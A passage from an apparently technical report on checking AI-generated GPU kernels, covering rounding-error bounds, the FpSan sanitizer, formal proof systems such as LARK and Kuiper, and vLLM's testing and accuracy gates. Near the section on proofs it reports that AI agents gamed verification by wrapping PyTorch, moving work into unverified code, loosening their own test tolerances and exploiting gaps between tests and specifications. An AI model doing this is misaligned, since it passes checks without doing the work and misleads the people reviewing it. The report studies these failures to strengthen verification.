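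The false-alarm rate of 1.1% is probably too optimistic. Sarkar set the tolerances using runs of correct kernels and then counted false alarms on runs of those same kernels, all on one type of GPU. When Shi applied the rule to new runs of correct kernels from three libraries, with PyTorch as the reference, it flagged 31% to 41% of the runs. Variations on the method, such as using a more precise reference, flagged 23% to 54%. On rows of nearly equal or nearly zero numbers, which magnify rounding errors in normalisation kernels, the rule flagged at least 90% of correct runs. Calibration can work for a fixed set of tests, but a team that changes the inputs has to calibrate again.

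### Bounds derived from rounding error

The size of an acceptable error can also be worked out from the computation itself. Each addition in fp32 rounds its result by at most a fraction u of its size, where u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. If all the roundings in a sum of N terms went in the same direction, the total error could grow in proportion to N. Usually some go up and others down, so they partly cancel and the error grows more like √N. Shi's method builds on a result by the mathematicians Nicholas Higham and Theo Mary, which for small errors comes to

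|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ λ · √N · u · (|t₁| + |t₂| + … + |t_N|)

where t₁ to t_N are the terms. The number λ sets how sure the tester wants to be, since the chance of a correct sum breaking the bound is at most about 2N·e^(−λ²/2).

For 4,096 terms of size 1 and a chance of one in a million, λ is about 6.8, so the bound is 6.8 × 64 × 0.00000006 × 4,096, or about 0.11. The worst-case bound uses N in place of λ√N and allows an error of 1. If half the terms are positive and half negative, the exact sum is 0 but the bound is still 0.11, because it depends on the sizes of the terms, not the size of the sum.

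Shah and Shrestha's 4ε√N rule is a simpler bound of this kind. But a real kernel does more than add, so Shi built numoracle, a tool that tracks errors through a whole computation. The tester writes a short program that defines the right answer and specifies where the kernel rounds intermediate results, and to which format. For each output number, the tool computes the answer in fp64 and how much error to allow for that particular input. Using fp64 matters because an ordinary reference can be less accurate than the kernel. In one case, PyTorch's default test rejected a 16-bit kernel's result of 0.00146484 because PyTorch's own 16-bit version returned 0.0018158, although the right answer was 0.00146491.

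Shi tested the method on 13 kernels from vLLM and two training libraries, Liger-Kernel and Unsloth. It caught 116 of 124 planted faults, while four fixed-tolerance tests caught 59 to 83. It raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two types of GPU. Shi also tried 400 ways of setting fixed tolerances for the Liger kernels. Those that kept false alarms to 1% caught at most 31 of 53 faults, while the derived bounds caught 50.

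The method also found two real bugs in a vLLM kernel. The first made the kernel read from the wrong place in memory when a user's sequence began partway through a block of tokens. Shi reran the old code, and the bounds exposed this bug in all 120 runs. The repaired version still contained a second bug, which the bounds exposed in 83 of 90 runs with a particular arrangement of sequences. vLLM's developers later fixed that bug too, and the bounds flagged none of the runs after that fix.

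A check takes a median of 83 times as long as the kernel, but the kernels take less than 0.2 milliseconds, and preparing the answer and checking it takes about 21 milliseconds in total. The programmer's time is likely to cost more than the computing time. The reference programs for the Liger kernels are 10 to 29 lines each, and a mistake about where the kernel rounds can cause false alarms or hide a fault.

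The √N bound also relies on rounding errors averaging out, which they don't for some inputs, as in the earlier example of adding 4,096 ones in fp16. Shi's tool can use worst-case bounds instead, but it then detected 89.7% of faulty Liger runs, down from 93.4%. For some extreme inputs, it can't compute a usable bound and reports the run as inconclusive. This happened in 634 of about 17,000 runs of correct kernels on unusual inputs.

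### Repeated runs compared bit by bit

Comparing repeated runs on the same input, as Wafer does, can expose data races as well as uninitialised memory. Shah and Shrestha do this with only four extra runs per kernel. They also check whether a later call overwrites an earlier output, which catches kernels that reuse their output memory.

A correct kernel can fail the comparison if its threads add their numbers to a shared total as they finish. With the numbers 2,048, 1 and 1 in fp16, such a kernel returns 2,048 or 2,050, depending on the order in which the threads finish. Developers sometimes accept this because making the threads wait for each other takes time. The team can require a fixed order, which may slow the kernel, or allow repeated outputs to differ by no more than the rounding bound. The looser check still catches a race that loses a large term.

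Identical outputs across repeated runs don't show that a kernel is correct, since a kernel that always returns zeros would pass, and they don't rule out a race. In *Measuring the Checker*, the standard test missed 58 of 198 faults created by removing a barrier, partly because threads rarely get out of step on small, regular arrays. Repeating the test on such arrays may not help, so the repeats should include runs with large and irregular sizes and runs on a busy GPU.

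### The chip's speed limit

No kernel can do arithmetic faster than the chip's peak rate or move data faster than its memory allows. Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates the shortest possible time for multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in bf16 on Nvidia's H100. Each of the 4,096² outputs needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of 137 billion operations. At the chip's peak of 990 trillion operations per second, these take about 0.14 milliseconds. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 100 million bytes, which takes 0.03 milliseconds at 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The arithmetic and the data transfer can overlap, so the minimum is the longer of the two times, 0.14 milliseconds. If someone reports 0.05 milliseconds, the kernel skipped work, used a faster number format or made the timer read too low.

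The calculation takes almost no compute, and Lin and colleagues built a system, SOLAR, that derives such limits automatically from PyTorch code. But the check catches only extreme cases. Good kernels normally run slower than the limit, so a kernel that skips a fifth of its work can still have a plausible runtime. The check also misses wrong results from slow kernels.

The check can also reject a legitimate shortcut. If one of the two matrices is diagonal, a kernel can use the row-scaling shortcut described earlier and move only about 67 million bytes. That takes 0.02 milliseconds, so the kernel could beat the 0.14-millisecond limit without cheating. A time below the limit is therefore a reason to read the code before rejecting the kernel.

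### FpSan

FpSan, the sanitizer OpenAI lists among its verification tools, needs no tolerance because it replaces floating-point arithmetic with integer arithmetic, where the order of additions doesn't affect the result. It keeps the kernel's other instructions, such as those that decide which data each thread reads.

Triton's official documentation, *Floating-Point Sanitizer (FpSan)*, describes FpSan as a mode of the Triton compiler. FpSan turns each floating-point number into an integer by scrambling its bits in a fixed, reversible way. Zero maps to 0 and one maps to 1. Additions and multiplications become integer operations that wrap around at a fixed size (2¹⁶ for a 16-bit format) and never round. In ordinary fp16, (2,048 + 1) + 1 and 2,048 + (1 + 1) give different answers. Under FpSan, 2,048 becomes some integer m, and both orders give m + 2.

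FpSan's output is meaningless as a number, so testers compare it only with another FpSan output. They usually run the optimised kernel and a simple, trusted one on the same inputs under FpSan and require identical results. If the optimised kernel drops a term, reads the wrong value or leaves out a factor, its result will almost certainly differ, however small the error would have been in ordinary arithmetic. This comparison would expose an output of all zeros, which KernelBench's softmax task accepts.

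FpSan also replaces the exponential function with an integer function for which exp(x + y) = exp(x) · exp(y) holds exactly. cp4space's *Schanuel's conjecture and the semantics of FPSan*, a blog post by one of the tool's developers, explains when two algebraically equal kernels are certain to match. They must use only addition, subtraction, multiplication, exponentials and the constants −1, 0 and 1, and the input values must not affect which instructions run. This covers matrix multiplication and most of attention. For kernels that use exponentials, the proof relies on Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved conjecture in number theory. If it is false, two equal kernels might not match. That would cause a false alarm but would not let a faulty kernel through.

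Under FpSan, correct kernels can produce different results if they use different operations. FpSan gives the square root and the reciprocal square root unrelated scrambling rules, so a kernel that computes 1/√x in one step will generally not match one that takes the root and then divides. Results can also differ when kernels round partial sums to a narrower format at different points. Triton has a setting that avoids this for sums, but with it a kernel that keeps its total in fp16 can match one that keeps it in fp32, although their real accuracy differs greatly.

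FpSan can't show whether rounding errors are acceptable, whether a number overflows, or whether the kernel handles NaNs and infinities correctly. Triton also warns against using it as a substitute for a race check, although a missing barrier may change the result. Like any test, it covers only the sizes and inputs that someone runs. It works on kernels written in Triton or its sister language Gluon, so the trusted kernel must also be in one of these languages, not PyTorch. The instrumented kernels run more slowly, but neither the documentation nor the blog post gives the size of the slowdown or the share of faulty kernels that FpSan catches.

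The table pairs each kind of bug with the test best suited to it.

| Bug | Test | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mishandled end of a row or block | Small odd sizes alongside regular ones | A few more runs |
| Dropped term, wrong operand or missing factor | FpSan comparison with a simple kernel | A second kernel in Triton or Gluon |
| Low-precision total or rounding too early | Derived error bound with an fp64 reference | A correct description of where the kernel rounds |
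| Data race or uninitialised memory | Repeated runs compared bit by bit | Rejects some correct kernels |
| Reused output memory | Check whether a second call changes the first output | One more run |
| Swallowed NaN or infinity | Exact matching of positions and signs | Rejects kernels not designed for such inputs |
| Wrong result at one exact value | Inputs equal to the operation's thresholds | Someone has to know the thresholds |
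| Skipped work | Speed limit, together with changed input values | Flags some legitimate shortcuts |

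## What does a formal proof of a kernel establish?

A formal proof covers every input to a kernel by reasoning about the program instead of running it. A test checks only the inputs chosen for it, and trying every input is impractical even for a kernel that adds two fp32 numbers. Two such numbers have about 2⁶⁴ possible combinations of values, which would take nearly 600 years to test at a billion per second.

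For example, the formula (x + |x|)/2 computes ReLU without a comparison, and proving it correct takes two cases. If x is negative, |x| equals −x and the formula gives 0. Otherwise |x| equals x and the formula gives x. Every number belongs to one of these cases, so the formula is right for all of them, which testing a million values could not show. Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2025), in *ProofWright*, had an AI agent write out this proof in full and extend it to arrays with any number of dimensions. A program called a proof assistant then checked it.

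### What Lean checks

Lean is one such proof assistant. Its user writes definitions, a statement about them and a proof, all in a formal language. Lean checks that each step of the proof follows from the definitions, from earlier results or from a few standard axioms. It rejects a wrong step whether a person or an AI model wrote it. A writer can skip a step by typing "sorry", so a team must also confirm that the finished proof has no such gaps and relies on no extra axioms.

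Lean can't tell whether the statement is the one the team needed. For a kernel, a useful statement has roughly this form:

For every input x and every state of the GPU's memory that contains x, the kernel finishes and its output equals reference(x).

To write this in Lean, someone first has to define what the reference computes and what each GPU instruction does. If either definition is wrong, Lean may accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

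### A matrix multiplication with one missing barrier

*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write Lean proofs about GPU kernels. Its main example is a matrix multiplication kernel of about 300 lines in PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language. Each output is a sum of 256 products, and the kernel adds 16 of them per round. In each round, the 32 threads of a block copy a slab of each matrix into shared memory, wait at a barrier, read the slabs and multiply. The next round overwrites the slabs.

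The kernel therefore needs a second barrier at the end of each round. Without it, a fast thread can start copying the next slab while a slower thread is still reading the old one. The faulty kernel can still pass every test, even repeated runs compared bit by bit, because on a given GPU all 32 threads may finish reading before any writes. PTX doesn't guarantee that order, so the kernel could fail on another chip or after a compiler update. The researchers invented this bug as an illustration, but it's realistic, since the faulty kernel lacks only one line.

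### How LARK proves a kernel

LARK starts from a model of the GPU, written in Lean before anyone has seen the kernel. The model's state records each thread's position in the program, its registers and the contents of each memory. Each instruction is a function that turns one state into the next. The researchers compared every definition with a real GPU on random inputs and found that they had defined one instruction as eˣ when it computes 2ˣ.

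A fixed program, not an agent, translates the kernel's text into this model. It then turns the result back into text, which must match the original byte for byte. It rejects any kernel that contains an instruction outside the model. Some instructions have no next state in certain situations, such as when they read unwritten memory or create a NaN, and a kernel that can reach such a situation can't receive a proof. The statement must also hold whatever the rest of memory contains, which rules out kernels that pass a test by reading the right answer left in memory.

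The model simplifies a real GPU in two ways. It computes with exact numbers, and between two barriers it runs the threads one after another, although a real GPU runs them at the same time. Running them in turn gives the right result only if the threads don't interfere with each other, so LARK first has to rule out data races. For any two threads a and b, and for every phase between barriers, Lean must confirm that

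- no location that a writes is one that b writes, and
- no location that a writes is one that b reads.

In the faulty matrix multiplication, reading the old slab and writing the new one fall into the same phase, so the check fails and produces a counterexample in which two threads use the same cell of shared memory. The second barrier puts the reading and writing in different phases, and the check succeeds. LARK can usually generate these race proofs without an agent. An agent takes over when the memory addresses are too complicated, as they were in five of the ten production kernels that the researchers tried.

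Next, an agent divides the kernel into segments. The translated kernel is a long list of single instructions, with little structure that a proof can use. The agent rewrites it as a short program with loops, so that the 16 rounds of the matrix multiplication become one piece of code that runs 16 times. Because the agent might make a mistake in the rewriting, it also has to prove in Lean that the short program and the original list always end in the same state.

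Finally, agents prove that the short program computes what the PyTorch reference computes. For a loop, they find a statement that stays true after every round. In the matrix multiplication, the running total for row i and column j after t rounds is

the sum of A[i,k] · B[k,j] for k from 0 to 16t − 1.

Before the first round, the total is 0 and the sum has no terms, so the statement is true. Each round adds the next 16 products, so if the statement was true before the round, it's true after it. After 16 rounds the sum contains all 256 products, as the definition of matrix multiplication requires. When Lean rejects a proof, the agent gets the error messages and tries again. If it keeps failing, another agent looks for the cause, which may be a hard proof, a bad division into segments or a wrong kernel. Its diagnosis affects only what the system tries next, since Lean alone decides whether to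 accept a proof.

### What LARK takes on trust

LARK, not an agent, writes the statement to be proved, using a description of the task that includes the kernel's arguments, the array shapes and the number of threads. The team still has to trust that the server will call the kernel as described. It also has to trust the GPU model, Lean itself, and a published theorem that threads without races give the same result in any order. Zhang, Nie and colleagues didn't prove that theorem in Lean.

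The proof also relies on the Lean definition of the PyTorch reference being correct. Agents help write this definition and no proof covers it, so LARK compares it with PyTorch on random inputs. Those tests can miss errors, but this is less of a problem than when testing an optimised kernel, because the reference is much shorter and simpler and contains no threads or barriers. A team can also check it once and use it for every later version of the kernel.

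### Results on benchmark and production kernels

The researchers first tried LARK on 12 single-operation kernels, such as softmax and matrix multiplication. With the open-weight model GLM 5.3 writing the proofs, LARK proved 10 of the 12 in PTX, 10 in AMD's language HIP and nine in CUDA. Two other models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, proved only the three simplest. On a harder set of five fused kernels, including attention, Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five and GLM 5.3 proved one. In every failure the agents ran out of attempts or money. None of the failures showed that a kernel was wrong, so a missing proof is weak evidence of a bug.

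To test whether LARK would accept faulty code, the researchers made 42 faulty versions of three kernels by changing an operator, an address, a barrier, a variable or a loop. LARK rejected all 42. It rejected 18 of them because one agent concluded, and a second agent confirmed, that the kernel computed the wrong function.

They then tried LARK on ten kernels from open-source projects, including the inference servers vLLM and SGLang. LARK proved nine, but the researchers had first changed what the code does in eight of them. The exception was a normalisation kernel from SGLang. In several kernels, the researchers replaced 64-bit indices with 32-bit ones. One vLLM kernel multiplies by weights stored in a 4-bit format, and they removed the code that unpacks those weights, so the proof does not cover one of the kernel's main jobs.

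LARK rejected the tenth kernel, a softmax from the training project llm.c, because of a data race in the original code. One thread reads a cell of the output while another thread may be writing it. The first thread discards the value, so the output is still correct and comparing it with a reference could not reveal the race. LARK rejects harmless races along with harmful ones because its check depends only on which memory locations the threads use. After a one-line change to the kernel, Opus 5.5 proved it.

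### What exact numbers leave out

LARK's proof would also miss several faults that the standard test misses. The proof treats numbers as exact, so a low-precision running total loses nothing and a softmax can't overflow. LARK could therefore prove a kernel correct despite either fault. The proof also assumes that inputs never contain NaNs, so it can pass a ReLU that turns a NaN into zero. LARK runs a normal GPU test alongside the proof and reports the tolerance, but this leaves rounding to the same kind of test shown to be unreliable in earlier sections. Derived error bounds would complement the proof better than a fixed tolerance.

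*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) proves statements about fp32 numbers instead. An agent writes a CUDA kernel, and two fixed translators turn the kernel and its PyTorch reference into Lean. The agent then has to prove that the kernel and the reference return exactly the same fp32 values, including NaNs and signed zeros.

This stricter requirement exposed small differences. Claude Opus 5 wrote a ReLU that returned −0 for an input of −0, where the reference returns +0. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote a softmax that found the largest score with CUDA's fmaxf, which ignores NaNs. The reference passes them on, so the proof failed in all five attempts. The signed zero will rarely matter, but the softmax has the same kind of fault as the kernels that hide NaNs.

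Lean has no exact definition of functions such as the exponential that matches the GPU's result. Browne and colleagues treat the exponential as an unknown function and prove that the kernel and the reference apply it to the same numbers in the same way. The proof holds as long as both use the same exponential routine, which may not be true if they run on different hardware.

Because the proof requires exact equality, the specification for matrix multiplication includes the order of the additions. Agents generally couldn't prove equality for a kernel that splits the sum among threads, as fast kernels do, even if it were more accurate. PyTorch doesn't specify the order of its additions, so the proof compares the kernel with a definition in Lean, whose results may differ from the digits PyTorch returns. Browne and colleagues weren't trying to write fast kernels. Their result is most useful for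 operations such as ReLU, where no addition needs reordering.

They chose 30 KernelBench tasks that their translators could handle. Opus 5 proved equality for all 30 and GPT-5.6 Terra for 18. Those proofs cover a sequential version of each kernel, in which the threads' work runs in order. A separate tool, VerCors, has to show that the parallel kernel has no data races or invalid memory accesses, and it succeeded for 23 tasks with each model. Both proofs succeeded for 22 tasks with Opus 5 and 11 with GPT-5.6 Terra. Even then, the team has to trust the translator that produced the sequential version and the automatic solver that finished many of the proofs.

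### Permissions, symbols and a safer language

VerCors rules out races by tracking permissions. A thread needs a permission of 1 to write to a memory location, and any fraction above 0 to read it. The permissions for one location can never add up to more than 1, so two threads can read it with a permission of ½ each, but while one thread has permission to write it, no other thread can read or write it. The programmer or an agent annotates the code to show how the threads share permissions, and VerCors checks that each thread has the permissions it needs.

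ProofWright, an earlier system, had an agent write these notes for CUDA kernels that Claude Sonnet 4 had generated. VerCors proved that 74 of 100 kernels for KernelBench's single-operation tasks had no races or invalid accesses. Another 17 went unproved because small changes in the formulas can make the automatic solver fail, even when the kernel is correct. Each kernel took about three minutes on average. Proofs that a kernel computes the right function succeeded for only 14% of the tasks, all of them simple operations that treat each number separately. People supplied ten annotated examples, reviewed what the agent had learned from them and checked part of the translation by hand.

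Chatterjee and colleagues also show a sigmoid kernel, written by GPT-4.1, with a race that unit tests and Nvidia's race checker both missed. The example is fairly weak, because in the printed code two blocks write to the same location only if each block has at most two threads, and they then write the same value. The race is also in main memory, and Martínez and Sorensen note that Nvidia's checker looks for races only in shared memory.

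Volta needs neither agents nor notes in the code. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, run two kernels on symbols instead of numbers and compare the resulting formulas. For a softmax of four scores, a plain kernel's first output becomes

e^x₁ / (e^x₁ + e^x₂ + e^x₃ + e^x₄).

If a kernel first subtracts the largest score, M, from every score, x₁ becomes x₁ − M, and so on. Every term then contains the factor e^(−M), which cancels, so the two formulas give equal outputs for all possible scores. *Racer* uses the same idea to look for bugs, by subtracting one formula from the other and using an algebra program to check whether the difference is zero.

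Volta checked each kernel in under three minutes. It verified three matrix multiplications by Claude Code, several attention kernels written by people, and a generated convolution that ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's. It also rejected three of the seven kernels in a well-known Nvidia tutorial because they rely on an old rule about the order in which threads run. But Volta works only with fixed array sizes, can't handle square roots of inputs, and, like LARK, uses exact numbers. It also compares only the first block of each kernel, assuming the rest behave alike, so it can miss mistakes at the end of an array, which usually affect the last block.

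Kuiper kernels are written in a different language, in which programs contain their own specifications. The language's checker rejects any kernel with an invalid memory access or a data race, and a tool translates accepted programs into CUDA. One proof can cover many array sizes, number formats and memory layouts. Martínez and Sorensen used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to write Kuiper kernels for all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks. In their text, they report 14 kernels whose specifications fix the exact floating-point result, but they mark 22 in their task-by-task list. The specifications for the other kernels require them to approximate the right answer but set no limit on the error. The two matrix-vector kernels mentioned earlier, with and without Kahan summation, meet the same specification, although one came far closer to PyTorch's result.

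A person planned the shared library, guided the agents when they got stuck and reviewed every kernel. With that library, a new kernel usually took 60 to 150 lines. A few technical proofs about how parts of the GPU share data are still missing. The generated kernels are also slower than hand-tuned ones. This isn't a limit of Kuiper itself, since Martínez, Köpcke and colleagues (2026) found in *Kuiper* that Kuiper programs can match handwritten CUDA and compete with Nvidia's own matrix library.

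Model2Kernel looks for memory errors in code that servers already use. This covers a gap in LARK, whose model has unlimited memory and integers of unlimited size, so a write past the end of an array does no harm there and an index can't overflow.

In one vLLM normalisation kernel, each thread calculates its position by multiplying the token's number by 896. The kernel stores the result in a 32-bit integer, which holds values up to about 2.147 billion. With 19 texts of 128,000 tokens each, the result reaches about 2.179 billion, which overflows the integer and sends the thread to the wrong place in memory. A server's settings determine whether it would ever process that many tokens in one pass.

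*Model2Kernel* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports 353 new bugs in kernels from vLLM, Hugging Face and research projects, with nine false alarms. Of these bugs, 328 were integer overflows and 25 were accesses outside an array. The system is fully automatic and distinguishes sizes that a model's design fixes from those that users control. But it found only 15 of 20 known vLLM bugs, so a clean result doesn't prove that a kernel is safe.

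| System | What it checks | Kernels | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARK | Same result as PyTorch over exact numbers, no races, at fixed sizes | 10 of 12 single operations, 5 of 5 fused kernels, 9 of 10 adapted production kernels | GPU model for each language, adaptation of production code |
| Lean and VerCors | Same fp32 result as the reference, no races or invalid accesses | 22 of 30 selected KernelBench tasks | Two translators and their definitions |
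| Kuiper | Exact or approximate result, no races or invalid accesses | All 100 single-operation KernelBench tasks | Shared library, guidance and review of every kernel |
| ProofWright | No races or invalid accesses, and the right function for simple operations | 74 of 100 for safety, 14 of 100 for function | Annotated examples, checks of the agent's notes |
| Volta | Same result as a reference kernel over exact numbers, no races, in the first block | Matrix multiplication, convolution, attention and sums | A trusted reference kernel and its launch settings |
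| Model2Kernel | Searches for overflows and accesses outside arrays | Existing kernels, mostly from inference software | None for each kernel |

### Should generated kernels come with proofs?

Martínez and Sorensen think they should. A model can exploit any difference between what the tests check and what the kernel should do, and adding tests only makes that difference smaller. They point out that a kernel could compute softmax correctly except when the input contains a secret value, which random tests would almost certainly never try. A proof that covers all inputs rules out such a kernel. It would also rule out GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut if the specification doesn't restrict inputs to positive numbers.

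A proof also lets the reviewer read a short specification instead of hundreds of lines of optimised code, and the specification stays the same when the model rewrites the kernel. Unlike an FpSan comparison, a proof covers inputs that nobody runs. These are good reasons to attempt a proof wherever the tools allow it, but numerical tests are still needed because most proofs so far ignore rounding.

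The main risk in a formal proof is that the specification is wrong. Chatterjee and colleagues print a ReLU kernel that is supposed to compute (x + |x|)/2 but is missing the brackets, so it computes x + |x|/2, which gives 3 instead of 2 for an input of 2. The kernel's specification is missing the same brackets, so a checker would accept the kernel. This may be only a misprint, but it shows how a proof can miss an error that any ordinary test would catch. Teams should therefore test proved kernels as well.

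Agents can also cheat on the proof. In Martínez and Sorensen's project, agents wrote wrappers that just called PyTorch, moved work into unverified code and loosened the tolerances of their own tests. Kuiper has a command, "admit", that accepts a claim without proof, so the researchers searched every finished kernel for it. A weak specification is harder to find this way. LARK avoids the problem by keeping agents away from the specification, but a team that lets agents write specifications needs a person to read them.

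Coverage is a larger problem for inference servers. LARK rejects kernels that use bf16 or 8-bit numbers, operations in which threads update a shared total, or the newer instructions that copy data while other work continues. Each of its theorems also covers only fixed array sizes, while a server's batch sizes and text lengths change constantly. The team could prove the kernel correct separately for a few sizes and have the server use another kernel for the rest, but this would be tedious when there are thousands of possible lengths. Kuiper's general proofs suit a server better, provided that Kuiper's kernels become fast enough.

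A kernel with a proof can still be fast. LARK's PTX kernels ran faster than the fastest available library on 11 of 14 tasks, though at small sizes. On one of the other tasks, LARK's kernel was slower than Nvidia's batched matrix multiplication, which uses some of the instructions that LARK rejects.

Yao (2026) writes in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that verified code is still so expensive that companies rarely use it in production. For GPU kernels, however, the amount of computing needed now looks modest. LARK with GLM 5.3 cost about $73 per proved single-operation kernel, including failed attempts. Browne and colleagues needed about nine hours on one workstation for all 30 tasks with Opus 5. That is little for a kernel that runs on thousands of chips, but too much for every candidate in a search, so it makes sense to run quick tests on all candidates and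 try to prove only the best.

People's time is the larger expense. Adding CUDA to LARK took up to 39 working days, even though the PTX version already existed, and someone has to define the new instructions that come with each generation of chips. A team that only needs to check for races can use a tool that takes less work. *SuperCollider* (2026) describes a detector that monitors kernels as they run. It found more than 90 races in CUDA libraries and benchmarks, including one in Nvidia's programming guide. The detector raises no false alarms, but it can miss races.

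AI models are also reducing the human work on larger projects. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* covers the 1,276 formal statements in a textbook on program proofs. Models translated 97% of them and proved the translations correct without help. People spent about two days on six very hard statements, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that the proofs alone would have taken people two and a half years. Software derived each specification from the original text, so nobody had to write one. Kernels that replace a PyTorch module have a similar advantage, because the module already defines the correct output, up to rounding.

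## What must a kernel pass before it reaches an inference server?

Developers have described three routes into production in some detail, and all three rely on tests, not proofs. The open-source server vLLM tests each change before merging it and each version before releasing it. Meta's KernelEvolve, which writes kernels mainly for the company's advertising models, tests candidates during the search that produces them. FlashInfer-Bench lets a server pick up a generated kernel without any change to the server's code. (OpenAI has named one of its verification tools, but not the tests its production kernels had to pass.)

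### vLLM's tests on each change

vLLM's developers merged 1,918 changes in June 2026, about 64 a day. Luu, in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, described a month later what a change has to go through. Quick automatic checks look at its formatting first. Once someone with the right to merge thinks the change is ready, the heavier tests start. The full suite has 266 jobs in 37 groups, but a script reads the change and schedules only the groups that seem relevant. A change to the documentation may need a handful of jobs, while a change to a few important kernels can start more than 100. A verdict takes one to two hours on average.

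vLLM depends on outside packages, including the kernel library FlashInfer, and its builds used to pick up new versions automatically. A test could pass on Monday and crash on Wednesday although nobody had touched the related vLLM code. The developers now fix the version of every package, update the versions from time to time and run the full suite whenever they do. New kernels that arrive inside a library therefore go through the tests too.

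Luu acknowledges that the script relies on a hand-maintained list of which tests belong to which source files, and that the list quickly goes out of date. If the list omits a feature that uses a changed kernel, the tests for that feature don't run before the merge. The developers also have no report of which lines of code their tests execute, so they don't know whether the tests reach every part of the server.

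Most jobs use small models. To save money, the developers divide large GPUs among jobs, splitting one H200 into seven partitions with 18 GB of memory each. Small models usually have smaller arrays than the models people serve, so these jobs can miss faults that appear only with large arrays. They would not catch the integer overflow in vLLM's normalisation kernel, for example, which occurs only with more than two million tokens in one pass.

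Some tests also fail occasionally because of a bad machine, an outside package or careless test code. The developers want to detect these flaky tests automatically and quarantine them. But a data race in a kernel can cause the same occasional failures, so someone should rule out a race before quarantining a kernel test.

Every night, a bot runs the full suite on the merged code and compares the results with the previous night's. If a test newly fails, the bot looks for the change that caused it and prepares a revert for a maintainer to approve. It proposes about 1.5 reverts a day and identifies the right failure and change around 70% of the time. That makes roughly one correctly identified breakage per day, or one for every 60 merges. The figure covers all of vLLM's code, not just kernels, and includes only breakages that some test can detect.

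### Two faults in version 0.20.0

In May 2026, vLLM's developers released version 0.20.0 and had to publish two emergency patches within days. One fault broke OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on Nvidia's Blackwell chips when the model was split across several GPUs. The other drastically slowed DeepSeek V4 on Nvidia's GB200 systems. Both passed CI because no test ran these models from start to finish on that hardware. Luu does not attribute either fault to AI-written code or say whether a kernel caused it, so the case is evidence only about vLLM's checks.

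The developers then built a system that tests whole models every night, covering 17 combinations of model and hardware. For each combination, it starts the server, measures the server's speed, and has the model answer questions from mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, including GSM8K. It also tests whether the model calls software functions correctly.

The same runs are now part of the release process. Every two weeks, a release manager picks the recent version with the best test results and adds late fixes to make a release candidate. Each candidate must pass the full CI suite, the speed tests and the accuracy tests. If it fails any of them, the developers fix it and run all three again, even if this delays the release. Once a candidate passes, they build 18 packages and container images for different platforms and briefly test those.

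Luu says the new system would have caught both faults. This is plausible for gpt-oss, since the nightly runs include that model and Blackwell chips. It is less certain for DeepSeek V4, because GB200 systems were planned but not yet included. The runs include Nvidia's B200, which has the same type of GPU, but the slowdown might not have appeared there.

vLLM supports more than 1,000 model architectures and 600 types of accelerator, so seventeen pairs are also a small sample. A kernel that runs only on models or chips outside that sample can reach a release after passing only CI. The accuracy runs come after the merge, so anyone using the latest merged code instead of a release may be running kernels that have passed only the selected CI jobs.

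### How small a loss can an accuracy gate detect?

Luu doesn't state how large a drop in accuracy makes a candidate fail. Chance limits how strict the gate can be. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and if a model answers 95% of them correctly, the standard error of its score (the typical size of its chance variation) is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,319) ≈ 0.0060, or 0.6 percentage points.

Each run contributes its own error, so the difference between two independent runs has a larger standard error than a single run, √2 × 0.6, or about 0.85 points.

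If a team is willing to stop 5% of sound candidates by mistake, it has to tolerate any measured drop of up to 1.645 × 0.85 = 1.4 points. A kernel that lowers the model's true accuracy by one point would then fail this gate only about a third of the time. One point means 13 more wrong answers on GSM8K, or one more in every hundred similar user requests.

Testing more models makes false alarms more frequent. If a team applied the 5% rule separately to 17 pairs, at least one pair would fail by chance in 58% of sound releases, since 1 − 0.95¹⁷ = 0.58. To bring the false alarm rate back to about 5%, the team would have to tolerate drops of up to 2.34 points on each pair. The table shows how often a gate would then detect a loss on one pair.

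| True loss in accuracy | Detected if the gate allows 1.4 points | Detected if the gate allows 2.34 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 15% | 2% |
| 1 point | 33% | 7% |
| 2 points | 74% | 36% |
| 3 points | 95% | 75% |

Smaller benchmarks are worse because each answer counts for more of the score. vLLM also uses the AIME, an American mathematics competition. One year's two papers have 30 questions in total, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

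A rare fault is hard to detect even with a large benchmark. A kernel that spoils one answer in 1,000 lowers the expected GSM8K score by about 0.1 points, and in roughly a quarter of runs the kernel spoils none of the answers. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would return about 1,000 spoiled answers each day.

Still, an accuracy gate tests whether all the kernels work together in the real server, which kernel tests can't do. *FastKernels* found that kernels often give wrong results in combination even when each passes separately. The gate can also catch the server calling a correct kernel with the wrong arguments. It works well for large errors, such as a fault that ruins most answers on one type of chip.

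### Comparing answers and token probabilities

The calculation above treats the two runs as independent, although both use the same questions. Both versions of the server will get most of the easy questions right and many of the hard ones wrong. Questions with the same result in both runs can't show whether the new kernel is better or worse, so a better test counts only the answers that changed.

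For example, suppose 20 answers that were right with the old kernel are wrong with the new one, and seven that were wrong are now right. The score has fallen by 13 questions, or one point, which the unpaired gate would let through. But if the new kernel were harmless, each of the 27 changes would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of 20 or more going the wrong way would be about 1%, the same as getting at least 20 heads in 27 coin tosses, so this result is good evidence of a real loss.

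The comparison is less useful when many answers change for other reasons. If 45 get worse and 32 get better, the score falls by the same 13 questions, but chance alone would produce a split at least that bad about 9% of the time. A team should therefore have both versions always choose the most probable token, because random choices would change many more answers. Some answers will still change, because when two tokens are almost equally probable, ordinary rounding differences can swap their order and change the rest of the answer.

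vLLM already stores what this test needs. For every question, its dashboard keeps the expected answer, the model's response and whether the response was correct. Luu recommends these records for investigating failures. Using them to compare a candidate with the last release would need no more GPU time, so it is an easy improvement for any team that keeps such records.

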